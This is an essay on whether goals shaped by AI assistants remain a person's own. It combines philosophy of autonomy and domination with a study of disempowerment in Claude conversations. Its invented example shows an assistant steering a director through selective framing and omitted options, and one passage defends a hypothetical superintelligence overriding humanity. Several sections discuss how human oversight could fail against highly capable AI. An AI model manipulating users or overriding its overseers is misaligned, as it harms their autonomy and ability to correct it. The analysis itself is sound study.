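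Helen's assistant learned what persuaded her. Over the year it moved debts to the top of her briefings and waiting times to the end. She approved savings faster after reading the phrase "a bill for the next director", so the assistant used it more often. Every figure was accurate. Nobody has shown Helen how the assistant chose its wording. If somebody did, she would be appalled and would put waiting times first again.

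Ruth's year was the same as Helen's until December, when an auditor showed her the record. She was angry, thought about it for two weeks, and kept the goal.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a second-order desire is a desire to have another desire, and a second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor might want to feel their craving so that he can understand them, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

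Frankfurt then compares two addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his craving and takes the drug anyway, so he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to renew the craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own, even though he couldn't have resisted it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave a similar account but also required *procedural independence*, meaning that nobody has manipulated or deceived the person in a way that spoils their reflection.

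By Frankfurt's standard, the goal belongs to all three directors, because each wants the books to balance and wants that aim to guide her work.

One standard objection to this account is that it leads to an endless regress. Helen approves of her goal, but why should her approval count as more truly hers than the goal does? If it counts only because she also approves of approving, the same question arises about that second approval, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to satisfaction, an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motive. Satisfaction would end the regress in the way that someone who has added up a bill twice and is content with the total can stop without a third check.

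This may stop the regress, but it makes the other objection harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that if someone has manipulated or oppressed a person, her judgments about her own desires may be as tainted as the desires. Someone who can give her a desire may also be able to make her content with it. Helen feels no restlessness about balancing the books, largely because of a year of well-chosen briefings.

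Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that if a person truly identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how that came about. Yet a passage in his 1971 essay, quoted in notes from Pomona College, suggests why many readers are uneasy. Frankfurt writes that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". In Helen's case, the match was neither her own doing nor chance.

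It is also unclear what identifying with a desire involves. If it means only admitting that one has the desire, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, a bad-tempered director who wishes she were calmer could say that her temper isn't hers.

### How the goal got there

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates philosophers who judge whether a preference is a person's own by the structure of her mind, as Frankfurt does, from those who look at how the preference formed. The American philosopher John Christman, who takes the second, historical approach, proposed in 1991 that a preference is a person's own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended. Nothing may block her from reflecting, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In practice, the test is whether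 she would reject the preference if she learned how it arose.

Christman's account gives different results for the directors. Priya knows how she came to her goal and is content with it. Helen would reject hers. Ruth has been through the exercise that Christman imagines, and she kept her goal. His account also avoids the regress, because it requires no further endorsement, only that a clear look at the goal's history would not put the person off it.

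Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), doubts that a person's own reaction can always settle whether a goal is theirs. He imagines two philosophers. Ann is extraordinarily productive because over many years she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he hires experts to study Ann and install her values in Beth overnight, removing the values that compete with them. Beth wakes up, notices the change, thinks it over and finds that she wholly favours a life spent on philosophy.

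Ann and Beth now have the same values, and both endorse them. Mele says Ann governs herself in this respect and Beth does not. The experts bypassed the abilities Beth would have used to form or revise her values, and they left her with values that she is practically unable to give up. If he is right, a complete account of self-government must consider more than a person's present state of mind.

If the dean confessed, Beth might thank him, because by Ann's values he did her a favour. So she might pass Christman's test and still fail Mele's. Christman could reply that she isn't reflecting freely, since she is judging by the installed values. But then the same doubt applies to Ruth, because a year of framing had helped to set the priorities she used when she spent two weeks considering whether balanced books mattered more than waits.

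Ruth's case is much milder than Beth's, though. Ruth could argue with the sentences she read, whereas the experts gave Beth nothing to argue with. For two weeks, Ruth could also realistically have gone back to her January priorities. Another check would be whether she can defend the goal to somebody who never read the briefings, without the loaded phrase and with the waiting times on the first page. Priya could do this easily. It would be unfair to demand that the January Ruth agree with her, because then nobody could ever grow into a new goal, but she should be able to say what her January self had missed.

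### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

The historical accounts rely on a difference between good and bad ways of acquiring values. Derk Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), argues that *compatibilists*, who think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes determined it, rely too heavily on this difference. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons.

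- **Case 1.** Neuroscientists use radio-like equipment to control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, and make it selfish.
- **Case 2.** The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have not touched him since.
- **Case 3.** Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
- **Case 4.** Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but in his world the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his selfish reasoning.

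In every case, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for moral responsibility. For example, he wants to act on the desire that moves him, and he would respond to some reasons not to kill. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum isn't responsible is that causes beyond his control determined what he did in all four cases.

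Some compatibilists reply that one of the steps does matter. In Case 1 Plum hardly seems to be reasoning for himself, and in Cases 1 and 2 somebody designed the result, which nobody did in Case 4. Pereboom responds to the point about design by supposing that the equipment came together by accident, and Plum seems no more responsible in that case. Similarly, nobody instructed Helen's assistant to change her priorities, and it drifted towards whatever worked. If removing the designer doesn't make Plum responsible, it is hard to see why the lack of a plan at the supplier should make Helen's goal more her own.

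Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but starts with the ordinary Plum of Case 4 and works back to Case 1. The two sides disagree about whether the Plum of Case 4 is responsible, so a fair-minded reader should start there with no opinion. If nothing important changes on the way back, the reader should have no opinion about Case 1 either. The logic is sound, but accepting it means taking seriously the idea that a man might be responsible for thoughts that scientists are feeding him. Mele replies instead that the verdict on Case 1 may have nothing to do with determinism. If the scientists' equipment had a small random chance of failing, the outcome would be undetermined, but Plum would still seem not to be responsible when it worked.

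Pereboom's subject is whether people deserve blame, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) also counts his view among accounts of autonomy. On such accounts, mind control only highlights what is true of every decision with causes outside a person's control. Priya, Helen and Ruth would then be in the same position as Ann and everybody else in a deterministic world. Telling the three apart requires a less demanding standard. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomous people needn't be the ultimate source of their desires and values, provided that they can assess them critically.

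### Enough to choose from

A person can assess her goals critically and still have had very few to assess. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives three conditions for being the author of one's own life: the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. He gives two examples of inadequate options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but he has only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal, and everything she does has to serve her escape from it.

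A hospital director has far more options than the man in Raz's pit, but Raz's condition still reveals a possible weakness in Priya's case that the other accounts miss. Although she checked the argument for putting the budget ahead of waiting times very carefully, if her assistant never mentioned that some hospitals agree with their funder to run a deficit in bad winters and repay it in good ones, she was choosing between two goals when there was a third.

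Narrow options can also change what people want. *Sour Grapes*, a 1983 book by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, because the fox's taste has adjusted to what he can get without his knowing it. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want what is available, as a runner with a ruined knee might do by taking up swimming. Similarly, a director who reads fifty briefings in which nobody asks the funder for more time may stop wanting to ask. If a colleague then suggests it, she may sincerely say that it isn't her style.

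Frankfurt's account gives no reason to question the sincerity of a person who willingly accepts severely constraining circumstances. Some philosophers therefore require *substantive* independence, under which such a person isn't autonomous. The encyclopedia's article on moral and political autonomy notes that this may reserve the label for ways of life that the theorist approves of. A nun who freely vows obedience, for example, would not qualify. It can also be insulting to tell poor people that their preferences aren't really theirs, and dangerous if officials then feel entitled to ignore those preferences.

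Someone can test this more gently in the director's case by putting the missing option back, with its costs worked out, and seeing whether she wants it. If she still refuses it, her preference may not have come from the option being unavailable.

### Comparing the verdicts

| Account | Priya | Helen | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: she endorses the goal | Hers | Hers | Hers |
| Christman: she would accept how it arose | Hers | Not hers | Hers, if her reflection was clear |
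| Mele: nothing bypassed her judgment and left her stuck with the goal | Hers | Unclear | Probably hers |
| Raz: ability, options and independence | Hers, if she had enough options | Not hers | Hers only since December, if at all |

It is unclear on Mele's account whether Helen's goal is her own, because the framing partly bypassed her judgment but she would drop the goal if she saw the record. She isn't stuck with it as Beth is with hers, but she has had no occasion to give it up.

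Accounts based on *responsiveness to reasons* give a less clear result. On these accounts, people govern themselves when the process that moves them would respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Priya's process did respond, since she caught an exaggeration. Helen is as able to respond to reasons as Priya is, and she would care if longer waits began to harm patients. But she would learn of the harm from the last page of a briefing whose opening pages had already influenced her. Whether the goal is hers therefore depends on whether we assess Helen alone or together with her assistant.

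The philosophers disagree about Ruth mostly because they are judging different things. Frankfurt looks at her attitude now, Christman at her attitude to the past, and Raz at the conditions she chose under, which her later approval can't change. It seems reasonable to say that the goal wasn't Ruth's in November but had become hers by the new year. The goal hadn't changed, but she had found out where it came from, had a real chance to drop it, and had her own reasons for keeping it. The director with the merger could make the twelve-month exercise hers in the same way, though so far she hasn't.

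Helen's case is the most worrying in practice. If a board member interviewed the three women in early December, before the auditor's visit, all would say the same thing and sound equally convinced.

### Competence and authenticity

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply these ideas to people who use AI to help them decide. They divide autonomy into *competence*, the ability to make informed judgments in one's field, and *authenticity*, which means that the values behind those judgments are one's own. A person can lose either in one field and keep it in others.

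They argue that competence suffers partly because AI systems rarely show when they are failing. Radiologists learn to recognise the signs of a bad scan, such as a patient who has not held their breath, and pilots train on warning lights. Someone reading an AI's recommendation usually gets no such signal, so she can't tell when to stop relying on it and examine it. Without those signals, her confidence is no longer even a rough guide to whether she is right. A director could therefore have goals that are entirely her own and still fail to notice that her decisions don't serve them.

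On authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues side with the historical accounts. They propose as a basic condition that a person should in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits who she is. This condition is weaker than Christman's, since a person who can notice a change wouldn't necessarily accept it. Helen could in principle find out if the supplier keeps the record and would hand it over on request, but not if there is no record or the supplier won't release it.

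Buijsman and colleagues also give reasons to think that people seldom notice an AI's influence on them. They report that in a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with biased writing assistants, only 10% of participants detected the bias when it agreed with their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't. They cite another experiment in which people classified medical images with a biased AI and kept making errors in the same direction after the AI was gone. Both experiments covered brief tasks. Buijsman and colleagues postulate that small shifts build up over months into a change of values, but nobody has yet followed people for long enough to confirm this.

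If it does happen, they think it is worse than a loss of competence. Skills can come back with practice, and sometimes they come back once the AI is removed. Someone whose values have changed has no obvious standpoint from which to look for the old ones, and part of her will resist looking.

They suggest two remedies: *positive friction*, which is design that interrupts the smooth flow of use so that people reflect on what they value, and a system that adapts to its user's values instead of changing them. The friction seems safer, because Helen's assistant was already an adaptive system and used what it learned about her to change her. A well-meant version would still have to decide which of Helen's priorities to adapt to. Matching those she held in December would entrench the shift, but a system that kept to its users' January priorities would hold Priya to a view that she had good reason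 to abandon.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in real use. They count a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to draft her comment on a plan to clear it. If the AI misinforms her about the wildlife, the failure is in her beliefs. If it quietly persuades her to give jobs more weight than her own values would, the failure is in her judgment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, the failure is in her action. By this definition, neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone is disempowering in itself.

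Researchers can't determine a person's real values from a chat transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. Software then grouped and summarised these conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private chats. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

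Anthropic's own summary of the research gives approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case involving value judgments, a user systematically hands moral questions to the AI, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would carry severe potential to distort beliefs. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Anthropic's chart puts business and finance, where a hospital budget would probably fall, at about 1.2%.

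Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of conversations. These often came from people who had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". In effect, these people answered no to Christman's question. Signs of distorted belief were more common, at 0.048%, and most of the people concerned kept their distorted beliefs. The December sample contained no clear case of distorted value judgment. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because the method would miss cases like Helen's, where the person doesn't recognise the harm and say so in the same chat.

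Helen's case might be missing from the broader figures too, because she never asked her assistant what a hospital should care about. The rating for value judgments measures whether users ask the AI for moral verdicts, and Anthropic stresses that people in these conversations usually sought the guidance themselves.

Among conversations that Claude's users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed above average where they had taken on false beliefs. Approval given at the time is therefore weak evidence that a person would stand by the result, and training a model on it could make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues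 tested this with one of the models that developers use to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did little to change how common such replies were.

In the same ratings data, which covers over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common. It rose sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain it. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may rate a conversation just to complain about one, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

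Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they were studying their employer's product. The other two authors came from outside. The study used one Claude model to grade conversations with other Claude models. The main results are not flattering to Anthropic, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other chatbots. But outsiders can't check the private conversations, and a grader that shares Claude's habits might miss problems in some of them. Sharma and colleagues warn that the classifiers make mistakes and that the figures are not precise estimates.

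They also rated each conversation separately, so their method would probably miss a goal that formed slowly. The change in Helen's priorities is visible only across the whole year, and only to somebody who knows what she thought in January.

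## Is a person free if a benevolent AI could steer them but does not?

Helen's assistant steered her for a year. Suppose a fourth director, Carol, uses the same software, which has learned just as much about her. It could work out which phrases make her sign quickly and how far down a page she reads, but it has never used any of this. Her briefings list every plan it finds, in the order she asked for. The philosophers' tests give no reason to doubt that Carol's goals are her own. Her only possible complaint is that the assistant, or the company that supplies it, could start steering her tomorrow without asking.

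### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Whether that is a real complaint depends on what freedom is. For the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, freedom in the ordinary sense, which he called negative liberty, meant being able to act without obstruction from other people. Nobody has obstructed Carol, so she is free in this sense. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) defends a different view, called republican after the political thought of ancient Rome. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could at any moment. For Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in some of the other's choices, with impunity and at will. Freedom is then the absence of domination, whether or not anyone interferes.

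Interference doesn't always reduce freedom on this view. In Pettit's example, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Domination also comes in degrees. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) treats the slave as the extreme case, because the law protects none of his choices, however much latitude his master allows. Any smaller gap in a person's protection also makes them somewhat less free. Carol is nowhere near a slave, but by this standard she is less free than a colleague whose supplier has signed an enforceable contract not to slant her briefings.

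Berlin compared freedom to the number of doors open to a person, including doors they have no wish to go through. If freedom depended only on the doors a person wanted to use, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. In a 2011 essay, Pettit pointed out that a prisoner might also get the door opened by charming the warder. He argued that if changing his own wishes doesn't make the prisoner free, changing the warder's shouldn't either. He concluded, in a passage Hamilton quotes, that freedom requires open doors and also that no doorkeeper can shut, jam or hide one "more or less without cost".

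An assistant that supplies the options can do all three. It can refuse to estimate a plan's cost, bury the plan under warnings or never mention it. The last of these happened to the director who merged the clinics, who never learned that she could have asked the funder for a second year. Carol's assistant leaves all her options open, but it could still close or hide them.

The slave knows about his master and has reason to flatter him, but Carol suspects nothing, which weakens the comparison between them. People do sometimes adapt to software as the slave adapts to his master. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. But Carol doesn't change her behavior, so a defender of Berlin could say that her supposed unfreedom makes no difference to her life. A republican would answer that the doorkeeper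 is still there even if she doesn't know about him.

A person can also be dominated and still be the author of her decisions. Carol is the author of hers because they come from her own goals and judgment, but she has no assurance that the same will be true of her next decision.

### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, who co-wrote the minotaur paper, applied Pettit's idea to a far more powerful doorkeeper: superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. Many people who worry about such AI hope to make it friendly, but Sparrow argued in 2023 that a friendly one would still be a bad outcome. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into steps, which run roughly as follows.

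1. People should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should not want to live under domination.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate people, so anyone who rejects domination should reject it too.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow mostly defends the third step. He argues that a superintelligence could interfere in people's choices arbitrarily, meaning that the people affected would have no reliable control over it. Its friendliness would limit what it wanted to do without reducing its power to interfere. Sparrow also considers an AI that asks people what they want and listens to the answers. A good government does that too, but its citizens can ultimately overthrow it, and he doubts that anyone could overthrow a superintelligence. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look each other in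 the eye as equals, and argues that nobody could do this with a machine whose goodwill they needed.

Luck explains why the best case matters so much. People board planes because the likely result is a safe landing. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking in which everyone was released after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board whatever the odds of a crash. If even a friendly superintelligence is bad, there is no need to estimate how likely an unfriendly one is.

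The second step is weaker than it looks, because someone can want to be free and still give up some freedom for something else, as a sailor does by signing on under a strict captain. The argument establishes a loss of freedom, but anyone who uses it against building such an AI also has to show that this loss outweighs the benefits.

### The same argument about God

Luck tests the argument by putting God in place of the AI. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which perfect goodness follows. Sparrow's reasons also apply to God, since God's goodness wouldn't remove the power to interfere, people couldn't depose God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist.

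That result is awkward for people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God, but it won't persuade a republican who is happy to live without a divine ruler. Luck's own solution applies to everyone because it rejects the argument's first step.

Luck describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first, its friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and the attack goes ahead. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. Only the second AI dominates humanity, yet the second future is plainly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as they can be while somebody can still step in for the right reasons. He compares this to childhood. Following the philosopher Anca Gheaus, he says that children could live free from domination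 only if parents lost the power to care for them properly.

Luck agrees with Sparrow that the friendly AI would dominate people and that they would be less free, and denies only that this would have to be bad. His example is persuasive partly because it stipulates that the AI intervenes for the right reasons, which the people under its power could not confirm. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He also accepts that parents are an imperfect comparison, because adults aren't vulnerable in the ways that children are. Parents also answer to courts and relatives, and their power fades as the child grows up.

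His example also supports giving an AI less power than Sparrow's would have. An AI could stop a war openly. Carol might likewise be glad of an assistant that openly refused to draft a plan that would kill patients, but it doesn't follow that she should be glad of one that could leave out lawful plans without telling her.

### Power that has to serve her interests

Suppose designers could make an assistant unable to act against its user's interests. Sparrow doubts that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent, and therefore as truly intelligent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

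If such an assistant is possible, whether it dominates Carol depends on what makes power arbitrary. In his earlier work, Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forced it to track the interests and opinions of the people affected. By that definition, an assistant that had to serve Carol's interests wouldn't dominate her. In the later work that Luck quotes, the test is whether the person affected controls the interference, so it matters who makes the assistant serve her interests. If the supplier's engineers decided what is good for hospital directors and Carol can't change it, she is living under their judgment. Pettit treats paternalism as a model case of domination because the paternalist acts on his own view of your interests and ranks your view below it.

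The later version suits the hospital better, because somebody would have to choose between Helen's January and December priorities, and if she doesn't, her supplier will.

### Whose power is it?

A master has a will, but it is far from clear that an AI assistant does. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automated systems can make people freer by replacing the discretion of officials. According to Hamilton, their reasons are that an algorithm has no will to dominate anyone with, leaves officials less room to apply the rules as they please, and is never hungry, proud or in a bad mood.

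This is a good argument for some software. If the finance chief used to decide which plans the director saw, a program that lists every plan saving £4 million, cheapest first, removes a power he could have abused. But a language model makes a fresh selection for each briefing instead of applying one fixed rule, and its supplier can change how it selects. Sparks and Jayaram attach a condition that covers the supplier. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, so that the system doesn't "simply transmit the will of its creators".

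Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that if the people who design or run a system effectively control it, they hold the power and the system is their tool. If the system has learned its behaviour and operates at a speed and scale beyond their control, it may hold power itself. It is enough that the system can substantially affect somebody, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. It need not be conscious or morally responsible. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of systems that hold power.

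The hidden commission then falls under the supplier's power. The flattery that nobody ordered is harder to classify, because Pettit's definitions of domination mention intentional interference, and a trained habit may not count as intentional. But the supplier's power is involved once it learns about the habit and can choose whether to correct it. Whose power it is determines what Carol can ask for. A supplier that controls its system can promise not to slant her briefings. If nobody controls the system, the supplier can compensate her, but she has little reason to rely on its promises about what the system will do.

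### Does the theory find domination everywhere?

Almost anybody could interfere with almost anybody else, which makes it hard to say when the ability to interfere amounts to domination. Gädeke (2019) uses the example of a mugger. If the ability to interfere is enough for domination, the mugger dominates everyone he could shoot, including people who walk past him unharmed. Gädeke responds by separating domination, which has a structural side, from power that somebody merely has the opportunity to use.

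That distinction fits the hospital well. A hacker who broke in and altered one briefing would be like the mugger. The supplier's power is more like the master's because it comes from a standing arrangement in which the hospital depends on the assistant and the contract lets the supplier change it at will.

Some critics go further and argue that on the republican view nobody could ever be free, because any group of strangers could overpower one person if they coordinated. *Preserving Republican Freedom* answers that republicans don't reject probability, and that societies should be designed to make secure protection from interference as probable as possible, even if they can't make it certain.

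This reply brings republicans closer to their opponents, who say that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Suppose two suppliers each have a 1% chance of slanting a director's briefings this year. One is honest because a slanted briefing would bring a large fine, and the other because its owner is a decent man. If only the probability matters, the two directors are equally free. A republican will say that the second director depends on the owner's goodwill. Lazar's reason to worry about goodwill is that the 2022 change of leadership at Twitter showed how easily a platform's intentions change with its owner. But an opponent can include the chance of a sale in the 1%, and then the two cases differ only in why the risk is low.

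The remaining disagreement is about whether depending on somebody's goodwill is bad in itself. The philosopher Niko Kolodny is sympathetic to republicans but has challenged the role they give to non-domination in deciding what the state should do. In *Replies*, he looks favourably on changing social arrangements until they give nobody more power, authority or undeserved regard than others. If inequality between people is the trouble, it hardly matters that Carol's software is cleverer than she is, but it matters a great deal if a few executives can influence what thousands of hospital directors see while the directors have no say over the executives.

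### Power that needs a justification

Lazar's account doesn't depend on whether Carol is dominated. He argues that whenever some people exercise power over others, those subject to that power have a presumptive objection based on individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. Good results may outweigh the objection but can't fully answer it.

Lazar describes three ways to have power over people: affecting their interests, changing their options, and shaping their beliefs and desires. An assistant that can, in his words, "select, distil, and narrate" information does at least the last two. It can't avoid this, because there is no neutral way to condense 300 documents. The effect on one person may be slight, as it was on average in the experiments with slanted search summaries. But Lazar also considers how many people a power reaches, and a small push to every hospital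 director in a country could change which services survive.

Such power is justified only if it meets three standards, which concern its purpose, how it is used and who holds it. Making AI beneficial or safe addresses only its purpose. The standard for how it is used requires treating like cases alike, giving people reasons they can understand, and letting them contest decisions before someone who can review the conduct of those in charge. Lazar doesn't ask all of this of every system, but he expects it where AI governs people.

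Lazar illustrates the standard of who with contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use technology from Apple and Google. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support human contact tracers. Lazar thinks this choice belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies weighed privacy and public health correctly. Their design took the choice away from those authorities. When the hospital's assistant defined a £4 million gap as a twelve-month savings exercise, it likewise made a choice that belonged to the director and her board.

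### Raising the cost of closing a door

Pettit's doorkeeper can close doors "more or less without cost", so Carol can reduce his power by making it harder or riskier for him to close them.

A customer can leave her AI supplier, so the supplier has a reason to treat her well, at least in matters she notices, such as price and obvious mistakes. She won't leave over a plan the supplier's AI omitted, because she doesn't know about it. Leaving also gets harder with time. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how governments that watch a highly capable AI perform well might hand it one task after another, each for a good reason, until they had little authority left. A hospital could likewise hand over its finance work until it had no finance team to go back to.

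A rival assistant is better at exposing omissions. If two assistants each have a one-in-five chance of leaving out a good plan, and their mistakes are independent, the plan will be missing from both of Carol's lists only one time in 25. If they always make the same mistakes, the second assistant adds nothing. The shared habits of the three models that rewrote personal stories suggest that some overlap is likely.

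With a right to contest, Carol can take an objection to somebody who must answer it and can act on it, and inspection can give her grounds for one. An auditor who reads the supplier's records, as Ruth's did, can find steering that Carol would never notice. The auditor needn't be as expert as the supplier. Rost points out that legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do. But with help from staff economists, they can tell whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. Carol doesn't have to oversee the assistant herself, so long as the auditor answers to people like her.

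Rost argues that these protections start to fail together when the AI is far more capable than everyone overseeing it. Legislators can hold even a secretive central bank to account and replace its leaders. But demanding reasons, asking questions and threatening replacement only work if overseers can judge the work for themselves. He distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning they could read in full and still not follow. A right to override the system is of little use if nobody can tell when to use it. The argument is theoretical and concerns an AI with binding authority over governments, but Rost expects the same problems to arise sooner with systems that only advise.

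If every assistant were that capable, Carol could still switch, but only to another assistant with the same power over her. Rost thinks several systems that check each other might help, and a rival would have a reason to point out what hers had hidden. But she would then have two accounts she couldn't check, and she might side with the more persuasive one. An auditor would need an AI of comparable ability to read the records, which would raise the same question about the auditor's AI.

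Carol could still say no and judge results she can see for herself. Rost suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. Filling cancelled appointments is one such area, because she would know within weeks whether fewer slots were going empty. If the system did badly, she could take the job back. But with a one-off budget, she would have to ask the assistant how the other plans would have turned out.

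## What tests could show who authored a joint decision?

Suppose the hospital's board wants to know whether its director still makes the budget decisions she signs. The board needs a test that would give a different result if she were not the author. Her signature is not such a test, and neither is her word, since Helen would sincerely have said that she was deciding for herself.

### Swapping the assistant, then the director

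One test is to replace each party in turn. The board has the director work through 100 budget problems with her usual assistant, then again with an assistant from another supplier. A different director then works through the same problems with the original assistant. After each swap, the board counts how many of the chosen plans have changed.

Suppose swapping assistants changes the plan in 45 cases and swapping directors changes it in 10. (These figures, like the others in the hospital example, are invented.) The hospital's plans would then depend far more on which software it bought than on whom it appointed as director.

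Some of the changes will be due to chance. A language model can answer the same request differently twice, and people change their minds from week to week, so the board should also rerun the original pair. If 8 plans change when the same pair repeats the task, the 10 changes after swapping directors are very weak evidence of the director's influence. The director will also remember the problems from the first round, so using several directors with similar experience would be safer.

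Even a clean result shows only that the outcomes depend on the assistant. Suppose the director had written two pages about her values, and her assistant followed them faithfully. The replacement assistant ignores the pages, so 45 plans change. The second director chooses from menus built around the first director's values, where one plan usually stands out, and changes only 10. The figures are the same as before, but the first director's goals determined nearly everything.

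A third run would help tell the two situations apart. The board keeps the assistant but replaces the two pages with pages by someone with other priorities. If 40 plans change, the assistant is following its instructions, but if three change, it is probably following something else. The run still can't show that the pages express her own goals, because a year of slanted briefings, like Helen's, could have influenced what she wrote.

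The number of outcomes that change when a director is replaced also depends on who the replacement is. Two directors who trained together may make similar choices even though each thinks for herself. A director who chose by rolling dice would change more outcomes than a careful one.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use a similar comparison to decide who is responsible for a bad outcome. In the systems they study, the AI decides when it is confident and passes the case to a person when it isn't. They ask whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If not, the mistake was avoidable, and they hold the AI and whoever designed its rule for asking for help responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake but the AI never asked for help, they still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because they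 think a responsible system should always consider asking. By the same reasoning, the assistant should arguably have mentioned the ambulance service's letter about the flooded road, even if the director would have merged the clinics anyway.

### When neither swap changes anything

One swap changed 45 of the 100 decisions and the other changed 10, so in at least 45 cases neither swap made a difference. Suppose the merger was one of those cases. The director would have chosen it without a briefing, and the assistant would have led almost any director to it. Counting changed decisions would then imply that neither the director nor the assistant mattered, which can't be right.

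For such cases, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures a person's responsibility by how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. If N changes are needed, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's degree is 1. For the merger, only the assistant's influence would have to be removed before the outcome depended on the director, so her degree is 1/2.

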